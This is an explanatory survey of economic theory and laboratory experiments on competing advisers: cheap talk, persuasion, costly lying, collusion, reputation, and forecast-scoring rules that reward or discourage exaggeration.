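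Battaglini points out that a client could get the truth more easily if he could commit himself in advance. He could announce that if the advisers disagree, he will take an action that everyone dislikes. Without such a commitment, he will want to go back on the threat as soon as they disagree.

The size of the disagreement makes little difference. If the reports are 0.501 and 0.500, the client still has to act at 0.7 or above, or at 0.301 or below. If the advisers are honest but each measures the state with a slight error, the high adviser will report the higher number about half the time, and each time the client will act about 0.2 away from two almost identical reports. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also looked for equilibria with *diagonal continuity*, in which the client's action is close to the state whenever both advisers' observations are.

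### Asking each adviser about the other's cause

Many decisions have more than one dimension, and this can give the client a way out. Suppose he has to divide a budget between education, the military and healthcare, an example from Ambrus and Takahashi. A left-wing analyst wants to spend more on education than is best for him, and a right-wing analyst wants to spend more on the military. Let the best amounts be E* and M*, the amounts he actually spends be E and M, and each analyst's bias be 20 million dollars. Their losses are then

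$$L_{\text{left}} = (E-E^*-20)^2+(M-M^*)^2, \qquad L_{\text{right}} = (E-E^*)^2+(M-M^*-20)^2 .$$

The client asks the left-wing analyst only about the military and the right-wing analyst only about education. The left-wing analyst would like to raise E, but her report affects only M, and she and the client both want M to equal M*. Likewise, the right-wing analyst's report affects only E, and that analyst agrees with the client about what E should be. Both analysts therefore tell the truth, and would do so even if their biases were 2,000 million.

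Battaglini (2002), in the published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that full revelation is generically possible in this way, however large the conflict of interest. The biases need not concern separate items. If the left-wing analyst also wants to cut the military, the client can let her report affect only the mix of spending on which her interests match his. The method fails if the two biases lie along the same line, as they always do when there is only one dimension, because both advisers are then neutral about the same things and the client has no neutral adviser on the rest.

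This equilibrium avoids the problem of far-fetched beliefs. With no limits on spending, any answer about education is compatible with any answer about the military, so the reports can never contradict each other. An occasional mistake by one analyst doesn't break the equilibrium, and neither analyst needs to know what the other wants. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) confirmed in the laboratory that a second adviser lets clients extract more information in such a setting.

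Battaglini used the result to explain a puzzle about the US Congress. In one-dimensional models, a legislature learns most from committees whose preferences are close to its own, yet many congressional committees have strong leanings. If several dimensions matter, even an extreme committee can be a good source, provided the legislature consults it on the right questions.

His opening example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act, in which car makers and environmentalists both knew more than the House of Representatives. Environmentalists talked almost entirely about health and pollution, and their opponents talked about jobs. The example illustrates the theory only loosely, because if each lobby was biased only on its own issue, the House should have asked the environmentalists about jobs and the car makers about health.

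### Limited budgets

Real budgets have limits, so the reports can conflict after all. Suppose the client has 100 million dollars to spend, and the right-wing analyst says that education needs 70 million while the left-wing analyst says that the military needs 60 million. These add up to more than the budget, so the client needs a response that neither analyst would want to provoke. Spending everything on healthcare would deter both, however biased they are, because it is the worst possible budget for each of them. But to justify it, he would have to believe that education and the military should get nothing, when he has just been told that both need a lot.

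Sometimes no such punishment exists. Suppose the right-wing analyst now wants to move money from education to the military. If the biases are very large, her worst budget puts everything into education, while the left-wing analyst's worst budgets put nothing into it. Ambrus and Takahashi proved that, when the set of possible states is bounded, full revelation is possible with arbitrarily large biases only if some state in that set is the worst outcome for both advisers. With small enough biases, full revelation is always possible.

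Requiring diagonal continuity makes full revelation much rarer. If the possible states form a two-dimensional region with a smooth edge, such as a disc, an equilibrium with this property can reveal everything only if the biases point in exactly the same direction, however small the biases are. Under mild conditions, two advisers still convey some information however large their biases are, as long as there is more than one dimension and the biases are not exactly opposite. A single adviser in one dimension conveys nothing if the bias is large enough.

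### Collusion and second opinions that cost money

So far each adviser has acted alone. The rule of believing the lower report fails if two advisers biased upwards can talk beforehand. With biases of 0.1, they can agree to report 0.6 when the state is 0.5. This gives both exactly the action they want, so neither has a reason to break the agreement.

Two advisers with opposite biases, b and −b, cannot both gain from moving the action away from the state, even with a side payment, because moving it a distance d raises their combined loss from 2b² to 2b² + 2d². If the biases are +0.3 and −0.1, however, their combined loss is smallest when the action is 0.1 above the state, so the more biased adviser could afford to pay the other to cooperate.

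*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) analyses collusion when misreporting is costly, for example because a manager has to divert staff to fabricate data. It finds that only one arrangement is efficient, robust to collusion and minimal: the client hears advisers with opposed interests one after the other, in public. This requires no mediator and no commitment by the client.

A client who cannot tell which advisers are biased may be worse off with more advisers to choose from. Thordal-Le Quement modelled a client who pays for each consultation and decides after each one whether to seek another. Some advisers are unbiased, and the others want his action to be as high as possible. A biased adviser has an incentive to imitate an unbiased one so that the client will stop asking, which makes each adviser's advice less informative. As a result, the client can be worse off when more advisers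 become available, when advisers become more trustworthy on average, or when consultations get cheaper.

### Rivals who announce their reporting rules

In the urn game with one red ball and two blue ones, the adviser who gained from every guess of "red" could commit to a rule that made the client guess red two times in three. A second adviser, who earns money whenever the client guesses blue, can also commit to a rule. If she always reports the true colour, the client guesses blue two times in three instead of one time in three, so the first adviser's rule no longer works.

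One adviser or the other can gain by revealing more until the client knows the colour of every ball. When the client thinks blue is more likely but isn't sure, the red adviser can identify some of the balls as certainly blue. This raises the chance that each remaining ball is red to even odds, and the client then guesses red for those. When the odds are even or favour red, the blue adviser can identify some balls as certainly red, leaving the chance of red for the others just below even, so that the client guesses blue for them.

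Gentzkow and Kamenica base their general argument on the fact that an adviser can add to what her rivals reveal but can't take any of it away. In *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (2017), they let each adviser choose any reporting rule, including one that depends on her rivals' reports, so she can single out exactly the cases that a rival has left vague. An outcome can't be an equilibrium if any adviser would prefer the client to know more, because she could bring that about by herself. The argument doesn't cover advisers who pick a rule at random.

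Competition doesn't always help if advisers have a narrower choice of what information to provide. Suppose one adviser can commission a full audit of a company and her rival can commission only a rough survey. She most wants the client to see the survey, but she prefers the audit to nothing. Alone, she orders the audit. If her rival orders the survey, she may add nothing, and the client learns less from two advisers than from one. The rival might prefer an audit but can't provide it. Gentzkow and Kamenica found that competition can either increase or reduce what advisers reveal. They identified the condition under which competing advisers never reveal less than they would if they colluded, which depends on the signals available to the advisers and not on what the advisers want.

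Directly opposed preferences can give a stronger guarantee. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which extends this theory to rival AI providers, describes a 2020 result by Ravindran and Cui that every equilibrium between such advisers reveals the state if their payoffs satisfy a technical condition. In the standard model, the condition requires the client to have a different best action in every state, as he does in the urn game. It fails if the client only bets on black or white but faces eleven possible racks. Advisers who care only about being chosen need a separate analysis. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) finds that such advisers also reveal more as their number grows, if they commit to disclosing the quality of their own proposals.

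| What advisers can do | Further assumptions | What the client learns | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold evidence but not fake it | He is sophisticated and knows their motives | One adviser may be enough | Milgrom and Roberts |
| Withhold evidence but not fake it | He is credulous | Opposed advisers can reveal everything, but competition alone is not generally enough | Milgrom and Roberts |
| Lie freely, reporting in turn | One dimension, biases in the same direction | No benefit from consulting both | Krishna and Morgan |
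| Lie freely, reporting in turn | One dimension, opposed biases | More than from one adviser, and possibly everything if there is a rebuttal | Krishna and Morgan |
| Lie freely, reporting together | One dimension, small opposed biases | Everything, but only with implausible beliefs | Ambrus and Takahashi; Battaglini |
| Lie freely, reporting together | Several dimensions without limits, biases not along one line | Everything, however large the biases | Battaglini |
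| Lie freely, reporting together | Bounded states, very large biases | Everything only if one state is the worst outcome for both | Ambrus and Takahashi |
| Commit to any reporting rule | Each adviser chooses one definite rule | At least as much as when advisers collude, if the outcomes can be ranked | Gentzkow and Kamenica |
| Commit to rules from a limited set | Some advisers can't fill the gaps that others leave | Possibly less than from one adviser | Gentzkow and Kamenica |

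## What happened when competing advisers were tested in the laboratory?

In laboratory tests, having a rival adviser has helped clients less reliably than theory suggests. Participants, mostly students, play advisers and clients and receive payments that depend on what the client decides. The experiments differ in whether advisers can lie, the penalty for lying and how the client can respond, and these differences explain much of the variation in results.

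### Opposed advisers who can lie for free

In *Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment*, Minozzi and Woon (2012) studied two advisers with opposed interests. Both knew the state, a number between −100 and 100. One wanted the client's action to be up to 50 above it, and the other wanted it up to 50 below. These biases changed every round, and each adviser knew only her own. Each of the three players earned 100 points a round, minus one for every unit between the client's action and the action that player wanted. The 66 advisers and 33 clients played 24 or 32 rounds with randomly chosen partners, and 150 points were worth a dollar.

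In the model behind the experiment, advisers dislike lying to some extent. The model predicts that both advisers will exaggerate, partly to offset each other, and that the client will choose the midpoint of their messages. In the experiment, clients stayed close to the midpoint, but advisers tended to exaggerate more in later rounds. Only 10 of the 66 advisers sent their least exaggerated message after their most exaggerated one.

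A client who always picks the midpoint of the two messages gives both advisers a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the state is 0 and each adviser has a bias of 20, so the high adviser wants the client to choose 20 and the low adviser wants −20. If the high adviser expects her rival to say −30, she has to say 70 to make the midpoint 20. If the low adviser expects that, she has to say −110 to make the midpoint −20. Each can keep exaggerating further in response to the other until both reach the ends of the scale, where their messages no longer depend on the state.

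Over time, clients became worse off, and advisers' exaggeration grew by more than their biases and experience of rivals could explain. Minozzi and Woon (2016) found that level-k reasoning and learning from past rounds explained only part of the growth in such a game. Calling the advisers "lobbyists" in two of the six earlier sessions made them respond more strongly to their biases at first, but not by the last round. Minozzi and Woon concluded that competition crowds out the dislike of lying, but they ran no sessions with a single adviser, so experience alone might have had the same effect. Single advisers also revealed less over time in the 2001 experiment by Blume and colleagues.

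*The limited value of a second opinion* (Minozzi and Woon, 2019) compared having one adviser with having two who reported in turn. In Krishna and Morgan's theory, a second adviser should help if her bias is opposed to the first one's. In the experiment, clients did no better with two advisers than with one, whether the biases were opposed or aligned. Advisers exaggerated in a simple way, and clients corrected for it and learned more than theory predicts. The second opinion may have added so little because a lone adviser who reveals more than predicted leaves less for a rival to add.

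Results were better when the decision had several dimensions, at least in simple settings. In *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Lai, Lim and Wang (2014) found that advisers behaved as Battaglini's theory predicts when each agreed with the client about one dimension, but did so less often when this agreement was missing in some states. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) also observed full revelation in some settings, but clients usually received only part of the information.

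### When lies cost money

Lobbyists and litigants often have to spend money to support a misleading claim. Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari (2024), in *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, measured this spending in an experiment with 192 students at the University of Trento. In each of 30 rounds, a computer drew a number between −100 and 100, usually fairly close to zero. The client guessed whether it was positive or negative, and earned 600 points if he was right and 200 if he was wrong. The first adviser earned 1,200 points if the client guessed "positive" and 400 if he guessed "negative", and the second earned the reverse. Both advisers saw the number and could report a different one, but they paid 8⅓ points for each unit by which they misstated it. For half of the participants, only the first adviser could report.

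A client with only one adviser can still guess right every time. Persuading him earns the adviser 800 points, which makes it worthwhile to distort her report by up to 96 units. If he guesses "positive" only when she reports 96 or more, it is just worthwhile for an adviser who sees 1 to report 96, but not for one who sees −1. The client therefore learns the sign, although advisers who see small positive numbers have to exaggerate greatly to convince him. In other equilibria he is often wrong, whether he has one adviser or two, so theory doesn't clearly predict whether competition helps.

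In the experiment, clients guessed correctly 72.2% of the time with one adviser and 74.0% with two, and their earnings did not differ significantly. Spending on misreporting rose from 86 points per group with one adviser to 182 with two. On these averages, the second adviser brought the client about 7 more points, while the advisers together spent 96 more on misreporting. The two advisers' combined earnings before costs were always 1,600 points, so the extra spending could only shift earnings from one adviser to the other.

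Two reports helped the client if they pointed to the same sign, in which case he was right 95% of the time. When they conflicted, he was right 49% of the time, no better than tossing a coin. Albertazzi and colleagues see this as partial support for the economist Gordon Tullock's 1975 argument that adversarial courts waste resources.

The cost of lying protected clients somewhat. If lying were free in this game, advice would be worthless in equilibrium and clients would be right only half the time.

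### When advisers can't lie

Some advisers can choose which test to run but can't change the result. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, studied this situation with 197 students at the University of Arizona, 92 in a version with one adviser and 105 in a version with two. A box held three red balls and seven blue ones, and the client had to guess the colour of a ball drawn at random. The first adviser earned money if the client guessed red, and the second if the client guessed blue. Neither adviser saw the ball. Each could use a perfect detector, a biased one or none, and the client saw which option she chose and any signal it gave. The first adviser's biased detector signalled "red" for every red ball and for 20% of blue ones. The second adviser's biased detector signalled "blue" for every blue ball and sometimes for a red one.

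As in the urn game with commitment, a lone adviser does best by reporting some blue balls as red. Her biased detector signals "red" 44% of the time, and 68% of those balls are red, so the client should follow it. With the perfect detector, the client would guess red only 30% of the time.

A rival who moves second changes this because she can respond to a red signal with her own biased detector. If the two signals conflict, the ball is probably blue, so the first adviser wins only when both detectors signal "red", which happens 24% of the time. The first adviser should therefore switch to the perfect detector, and the client should always learn the colour.

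Competition helped, though less than predicted. Clients guessed correctly 93% of the time with two advisers and 86% with one. But first advisers chose the perfect detector in only 34% of rounds, compared with 25% when they had no rival. Wu and Ye attribute 73% of the gain in information to the second adviser's own evidence and 27% to the change in the first adviser's behaviour. When they excluded people who often chose no detector, the split was even.

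The biased detector earned first advisers about as much as the perfect one, so they had little reason to reveal more. This happened because rivals chose the best response to a biased red signal only 56% of the time, and clients who then saw conflicting signals still guessed red in almost a quarter of cases. More evidence can also be harder to use. According to Wu and Ye, Battaglini and three colleagues found in 2019 that consulting several committees did not give a legislature significantly more information than consulting one, which they attributed to confusion.

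Sheth (2019), in *Disclosure of information under competition*, tested a different kind of rivalry, in which each adviser wanted the client to choose her. In the experiment, 173 participants at the University of Nottingham played 30 rounds. Each adviser saw a number from 1 to 5, like the quality of her own product, and could reveal it or stay silent, but not lie. The adviser earned more when the client's guess was higher, and the client earned more when his guess was closer to the actual number. When there were two advisers, the client guessed both numbers and named a favourite, who had a 75% chance of being the adviser paid that round.

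As with verifiable disclosure in the urn game, theory predicts that even a lone adviser will reveal any number above 1. In practice, lone advisers revealed a 2 only 25% of the time and a 3 only 71% of the time. With a rival, these figures rose to 41% and 85%. Clients earned more with two advisers because advisers revealed more and clients could favour those who did. Without the benefit of choosing, the gain was only marginally significant. Clients with two advisers were no more suspicious of silence, guessing an average of 2.2 for a silent adviser when the true average was 1.6.

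More disclosure doesn't always help the client. Sheth describes an auction experiment by Penczynski and Zhang in which competition also led sellers to disclose more. Buyers didn't account for the sellers' selective use of evidence and were no better off.

### Advisers who promote their own projects

Competition to be chosen can backfire if advisers can lie. Martínez-Carrasco, Schmidbauer and Hamman (2025), in *Project selection with biased advice*, modelled division managers (the advisers) who each want the chief executive (the client) to fund their own project. In the basic version, each project has a 10% chance of being good. A good project is worth $10, and any other is worth $2. The client and the adviser whose project he accepts each earn its value, and the other advisers earn nothing. Each adviser knows only her own project and tells the client it is "high" or "low". If the client rejects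 every project, all the advisers draw new ones.

A lone adviser and the client would both want to wait for a good project, but competition creates a conflict between them because a rival may win first. The table shows what an adviser with a poor project can expect to earn if her rivals are honest and the client accepts only projects that an adviser calls "high".

| Value of a poor project | Number of advisers | Expected earnings if she admits it is poor | Expected earnings if she calls it "high" |
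|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dollars | 2 | 4.50 | 1.90 |
| 2 dollars | 3 | 2.70 | 1.81 |
| 3.50 dollars | 2 | 4.50 | 3.33 |
| 3.50 dollars | 3 | 2.70 | 3.16 |

A third adviser makes honesty less profitable, and when poor projects are worth 3.50 dollars, lying pays better.

In a first experiment, 277 people played the game once. With poor projects worth $2, adding a third adviser reduced honest reports about them by 13 percentage points. In a second experiment, 154 advisers and 65 clients played it ten times with changing partners. The third adviser reduced honesty by 21 points when poor projects were worth $2 and by 24 points when they were worth $3.50. Clients also accepted more poor projects after being told they were good. Honesty declined slowly with experience, but advisers still reported 40 to 50% of poor projects honestly where the theory predicts that advice will carry no information.

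Albertazzi and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2023 experiment by Agranov and colleagues, in which sellers who knew the quality of their products competed for buyers. Competition made sellers lie more often and made buyers more credulous, and both sides ended up worse off.

### Repeat custom and voluntary payments

Advisers may behave differently if the client can remember who misled him or reward good advice. Angelova and Regner (2018), in *Can a Bonus Overcome Moral Hazard?*, tested both possibilities with 480 students at the University of Jena. An adviser saw four options and recommended one as the best for her client. One option paid her 10 tokens and him 5, another paid her 5 and him 10, and the other two paid her 5 and him 2. She also set a fee of up to 2 tokens, and the client decided whether to pay it and whether to follow her advice. He could tell from his earnings whether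 she had told the truth.

The experiment had eight versions, each with 60 students. They played 15 rounds in groups of five advisers and five clients. In four versions, clients chose among the five advisers, who could each serve several clients at once. In some versions, advisers had identification numbers, so clients could recognise those they had dealt with before. In some, clients could pay a bonus after seeing how the advice turned out. If everyone cared only about money, clients would never pay bonuses, and advisers without identification numbers would never tell the truth.

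The table shows how often advice was truthful, with the client's average profit per round in brackets.

| | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus or identification | 27% (5.8 tokens) | 44% (7.3 tokens) |
| Bonus | 33% (6.3 tokens) | 62% (8.2 tokens) |
| Identification | 32% (6.1 tokens) | 74% (9.0 tokens) |
| Bonus and identification | 56% (7.6 tokens) | 75% (9.2 tokens) |

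Honesty was higher with competition in every row. The reason is clearest when clients could recognise advisers, since a client who caught one lying could switch to another in the next round. It is less obvious why competition helped when advisers were anonymous and clients could choose only by fee. Part of the clients' extra profit came from lower fees, which averaged 0.74 tokens with competition and 1.13 without.

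Without competition, the bonus and identification significantly increased honesty only when combined. With competition, each increased honesty on its own, and adding the bonus to identification did not significantly increase it further. Angelova and Regner conclude that a voluntary payment can partly replace competition or reputation when one of them is missing.

The bonuses were too small to make up for what advisers lost by being honest. Clients who followed truthful advice paid a bonus between 67% and 83% of the time, depending on the version, and the average bonus was between 1.3 and 1.7 tokens. An adviser gave up 5 tokens by telling a client the truth, so she must also have been responding to something else, such as goodwill or the hope of keeping him. The hope of future business seems to have mattered, because truthful advice dropped sharply in the last round of the versions with competition.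 Bonuses almost disappeared in that round too.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could advisers lie? | What the client could do | Effect of more competition on the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minozzi and Woon (2012) | Yes, for free | Discount the messages | Unknown, but he lost more as exaggeration grew |
| Minozzi and Woon (2019) | Yes, for free | Discount the messages | None |
| Albertazzi and colleagues | Yes, at a cost | Compare the reports | No significant gain, and twice the spending on distortion |
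| Wu and Ye | No, but they could choose a biased test | Weigh the signals by their known error rates | Correct guesses rose from 86% to 93% |
| Sheth | No, but they could stay silent | Favour an adviser who disclosed | Higher earnings |
| Martínez-Carrasco and colleagues | Yes, for free | Reject every project and wait | More poor projects accepted after lies |
| Angelova and Regner | Yes, for free | Change advisers and, in some versions, recognise liars or pay a bonus | Higher profits |

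Directly opposed interests don't explain where competition between advisers helped the client. Albertazzi and colleagues and Wu and Ye both studied advisers who wanted opposite answers to a question with two possible answers, but only Wu and Ye found a clear benefit. Their clients knew how often each detector made mistakes, so they could learn something from conflicting signals. In Albertazzi and colleagues' experiment, clients who received conflicting reports had to guess which adviser had lied. Competition also helped in Sheth's game, where the advisers reported on different numbers.

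Making lies expensive does not work as well as making them impossible. Albertazzi and colleagues found that an adviser with a rival spent about as much on misreporting as one without, so adding a second adviser roughly doubled total spending. Adding a rival would avoid this waste only if it made lying less worthwhile, which did not happen in their experiment.

When advisers can lie freely, it seems to matter whether the client can penalise the one who lied. A client who rejects every project makes honest advisers wait too, whereas one who recognises a liar and goes elsewhere penalises only that adviser. In Angelova and Regner's experiment, advisers were far more honest when clients could do this than when advisers competed anonymously. That comparison is more reliable than most in the table because it comes from a single game, while the other experiments differ in many ways at once.

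## When does lying help an adviser get chosen?

Clients in Angelova and Regner's experiment could catch a liar by looking at their own earnings. This is harder when outcomes depend partly on luck, because a client can't easily tell a lie from an honest forecast that turned out wrong. An adviser who only wants to be chosen can exploit this. Lying helps her mainly when she is well behind her rival and the evidence is weak, and how much it helps depends on how the client scores the advisers.

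### The client's rule

The game that Kurvers and colleagues analysed has a fixed number of rounds, and each of the two advisers wants the client to follow her in as many as possible. In each round, the client first chooses an adviser. Both advisers then learn p, the probability that black will win, and each announces a probability of black, s, which may differ from p. The client bets on black if the chosen adviser's s is above one half and on white if it is below. He also hears the other adviser's announcement.

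After the draw, the client looks at the probability c that each adviser gave to the winning colour, which is s if black won and 1 − s if white won. He then updates their influence weights, which add up to 1:

$$w_i^{*}=\frac{w_i\,c_i^{2}}{w_1c_1^{2}+w_2c_2^{2}} .$$

For example, suppose both weights are 0.5, one adviser gives black 60%, the other gives it 30%, and black wins. The squares of these probabilities are 0.36 and 0.09, so the new weights are 0.8 and 0.2. If both advisers announce the same probability, the weights don't change. In the next round, the client follows the adviser with the higher weight, or stays with his current adviser if the weights are equal.

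This rule is fixed, and it is not a best response. Kurvers and colleagues based it on how human clients had behaved in earlier experiments. A client who understood the game would have no reason to follow it, because both advisers see the same p and are therefore equally well informed. The equilibria below are therefore between the two advisers only.

### The last round

In one example, set in the last round in which advice can still affect whom the client follows, the selected adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored adviser has 0.2. Here p is 0.4, so white is the better bet. The ignored adviser takes over if $0.2\,c_2^2$ exceeds $0.8\,c_1^2$, which means she must have given the winning colour more than twice the probability that her rival gave it.

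If both advisers honestly give black a probability of 0.4, the weights don't change and the ignored adviser can't take over. Exaggerating the case for white doesn't help her either. The selected adviser has given white 0.6, so to overtake her when white wins, the ignored adviser would have to announce a probability above 1.2, which is impossible. The selected adviser is vulnerable only if black wins, because she gave it just 0.4. The ignored adviser therefore has to back black, the colour she expects to lose. If she announces that black is certain, she takes over whenever black wins, which is 40% of the time.

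A strategic rival will anticipate this. Kurvers and colleagues let the advisers announce only multiples of one ninth, from 0 to 1. The selected adviser can say 4/9, which slightly favours white, or 5/9, which slightly favours black. If she says 5/9, the ignored adviser can no longer beat her by claiming that black is certain, because 1 is less than twice 5/9. But she has given white only 4/9, so if white wins, an ignored adviser who claimed that white was certain will beat her. The table shows the ignored adviser's chance of taking over.

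| | Ignored adviser is certain of white (s = 0) | Ignored adviser is certain of black (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected adviser says 4/9 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Selected adviser says 5/9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Neither adviser has any other announcement that serves her better. The selected adviser wants to match her rival and the ignored adviser wants to differ, so both use mixed strategies. If the selected adviser says 4/9 with probability x, the ignored adviser wins 0.4x of the time by backing black and 0.6(1 − x) of the time by backing white. These are equal when x is 0.6. The same reasoning makes the ignored adviser claim certainty of black 60% of the time and of white 40% of the time. Her chance of taking over is then 0.24, or in general

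$$p(1-p)=p-p^2 .$$

Her chance is therefore 0.24 against a strategic rival and 0.40 against an honest one, but zero if both advisers are honest. In equilibrium she backs the less likely colour more often than the likely one. She depends on luck, so her chance peaks at 0.25 when the colours are equally likely and falls to zero when the evidence settles the matter.

The weight of 0.8 is a borderline case. If the selected adviser could announce exactly 50%, which is not a multiple of one ninth, a claim of certainty could at best produce a tie, and the client would stay with her. With a weight just below 0.8, announcing 50% would no longer protect her, and the advisers would face the same two-by-two game again.

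### Why trailing badly favours extreme claims

An ignored adviser who is only slightly behind doesn't need to contradict the evidence. The next table keeps p at 0.4 and assumes that the selected adviser honestly reports it, while the ignored adviser can announce any number.

| Ignored adviser's weight | Her best claim in the last round | Chance of taking over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | White, at least 74% sure | 0.60 |
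| 0.30 | White, at least 92% sure | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | Black, more than 80% sure | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | Black, at least 96% sure | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | No claim is enough | 0 |

With a weight of 0.40, the ignored adviser only has to exaggerate her confidence in white, the likelier colour, and she takes over if white wins. As her weight falls, she has to sound more confident, until even claiming certainty about white is not enough. She then has to switch to black, because an honest rival has more to lose if black wins. Kurvers and colleagues found the same change when they compared ignored advisers with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. When the evidence was strong, advisers at both weights could stay closer to the truth.

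Being only slightly behind is less valuable against a strategic rival. Kurvers and colleagues put the ignored adviser's chance in the last round, averaged over all values of p, at about 0.25 when the weights are nearly equal and 0.17 when her weight is 0.2. She has no chance if her weight is below about 0.164.

### Earlier rounds

Kurvers and colleagues solve the game by *backward induction*, which means starting with the last round and using its solution to work out the one before. In the second-to-last round, an adviser has to consider both whether the client will follow her next and what weight she will carry forward. Nobody yet knows the next p, so the value of a weight is an average. For a selected adviser with a weight of 0.8 it is

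$$\int_0^1 (p^2-p+1)\,dp = \tfrac{5}{6},$$

which leaves her rival one chance in six.

Suppose p is again 0.4 and the selected adviser says 4/9. If the ignored adviser agrees, the client won't follow her next, and she can expect only the 0.17 from the last round. If she says that black is certain and black wins, her weight rises to 0.56, the client switches to her, and she keeps him about three times in four. If white wins, her weight falls to zero and stays there, because the rule multiplies the old weight. Claiming certainty is still worth 0.4 × 1.76, or about 0.70, which is much better than agreeing. In equilibrium the ignored adviser again claims certainty of black 60% of the time, while the selected adviser leans slightly more towards 4/9 than in the last round.

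Kurvers and colleagues worked out only these two rounds in detail. With more rounds, the ignored adviser has more to lose, so she should wait for better odds before lying, but she should still lie. Suppose she has a weight of 0.2, faces an honest rival, and in each round either copies that rival or stakes everything on the less likely colour. If the gamble succeeds, she can be honest from then on, because identical advice leaves the weights unchanged and the client stays with her. When the client has two more choices to make, she should gamble if the less likely colour has at least a 12.5% chance, but when he has ten, she should wait until it has about a 30% chance.

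### A third adviser

Kurvers and colleagues suspect that more competitors would push advice further from the truth, though they analysed only two. A small extension of their last round supports this. Suppose the honest selected adviser has a weight of 0.5, two ignored advisers have 0.25 each, and p is still 0.4. If only one ignored adviser claims that white is certain, she takes over 60% of the time. If both do, they tie, and each can expect 0.3. One of them does better to claim that black is certain, which gives her 0.4. This outright lie is worthwhile because the other ignored adviser is already exaggerating. With a single ignored adviser at the same two-to-one disadvantage, exaggeration would have been enough.

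Whether lying helps an adviser get chosen depends on the weights. If the selected adviser has a weight of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, both ignored advisers back black and share the 40% chance, so the extra competitor only makes lying less useful.

### What the client loses

The ignored adviser's lies don't cost the client anything directly, because he doesn't bet on them. He loses because the selected adviser has to guard against them. With p at 0.4, she recommends white 60% of the time and black 40% of the time, so he wins with probability

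$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52 .$$

Honest advice would have given him 0.60. For any p, he wins with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, whereas with honest advice he would win with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Averaged over all values of p, his chance of winning is 2/3 instead of 3/4. Kurvers and colleagues calculated only the advisers' gains, but these figures follow directly from their last-round equilibrium. The figures also hold in the other equilibria, because in all 15 of her equilibrium strategies at this weight, the selected adviser favours white with probability 1 − p and black with probability p.

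Kurvers and colleagues are therefore a little generous when they describe the selected adviser as truthful in their summary. Her report of 4/9 is close to the truth when p is 0.4, but she may also say 4/9 when p is 0.1, which hides strong evidence for white. When p is 0.1, she also recommends black one time in ten.

The client would do no better if he could hear both advisers before betting. Suppose the client knows the equilibrium but not p, and the selected adviser says 4/9 or 5/9. When the advisers favour different colours, the client should follow the selected one. When they favour the same colour, the two colours are equally likely to win, because one adviser tends to follow the evidence and the other tends to oppose it. The client's average chance of winning is still 2/3.

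The client's loss also depends on having two strategic advisers. If the selected adviser knows that her rival is honest, she can keep her place by being honest too, and the client then gets the best available advice.

### Changing how the client keeps score

Two features of the client's rule encourage misreporting. He squares the probabilities, and he follows only the adviser with the higher weight.

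Squaring rewards false confidence even without a rival. Suppose an adviser's weight is multiplied by c², and she wants it to be as high as possible. With p at 0.4, an honest report multiplies it by 0.28 on average, while claiming that white is certain multiplies it by 0.60. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) showed that honesty is always best for such an adviser only if the multiplier is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when she reports what she believes. Subtracting a fixed fraction of the squared error from 1 gives a proper rule, but using the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead does not. Under the distance rule, an adviser who thinks black has a 49% chance does best to report 0%.

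Following only the leader causes a different problem, because an ignored adviser gains no more by finishing just behind than by finishing far behind, and so has little reason to be careful. This would be true even if the client stopped squaring the probabilities. If the weights were 0.7 and 0.3, p were 0.4 and the selected adviser were honest, the ignored adviser would still have a 40% chance of overtaking her by claiming that black is certain, and no chance with any claim about white.

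*Optimal Reporting of Predictions* (Bayarri and DeGroot, 1989) studies experts who care about their updated weights and identifies the only ways of valuing weight that always make honesty optimal. For example, if weights are updated in proportion to c, an adviser who cares about the logarithm of the ratio of her weight to her rival's will be honest whatever her rival forecasts. Honesty is not always optimal for an adviser who cares only about who is ahead.

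Kurvers and colleagues also considered a client who chooses each adviser with a probability equal to that adviser's weight. When the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the stronger adviser now tells the truth or comes very close to it, while the weaker one still misreports and tends towards the extremes when evidence is weak. When the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, both stay close to the truth.

In the last round, with an honest rival and p at 0.4, whether lying helps an adviser depends on her weight. With a weight of 0.2, she has a 20% chance of selection if she agrees with her rival, about 24% if she claims that black is certain and 25% if she claims that white is. With a weight of 0.4, the chances are 40%, 32% and 39%. Small departures from the truth raise her chance if her weight is below one quarter and lower it if her weight is above. If the client used c instead of c², honesty against an honest rival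 would be best at any weight. Choosing by probability therefore removes the special advantage of contradicting the evidence, but an adviser who is far behind can still gain from false confidence because the client squares c.

Even a proper scoring rule can reward misreporting when advisers care about their share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, give an example in which one expert thinks an event has a 50% chance and at least two others say 0%. If the event happens, all the others lose weight, so each unit of weight she keeps is a larger share of the total. This gives her a reason to report slightly more than 50%. With three experts and a rule that removes at most half of an expert's weight after a bad forecast, her best report is about 53%.

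Their remedy compares each expert's error with the average. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of selecting expert i, $\ell_i$ is her squared error and $\bar\ell$ is the average error weighted by these probabilities, then

$$\pi_i^{*}=\pi_i\bigl(1-\eta(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\bigr),$$

where η sets how fast the probabilities change. An expert's next selection probability now falls in direct proportion to her own squared error, so she maximises it by reporting her actual belief. The client gives up little in accuracy. With two experts and 10,000 rounds, his average error exceeds that of the better expert by less than 0.02 a round, on a scale from 0 to 1.

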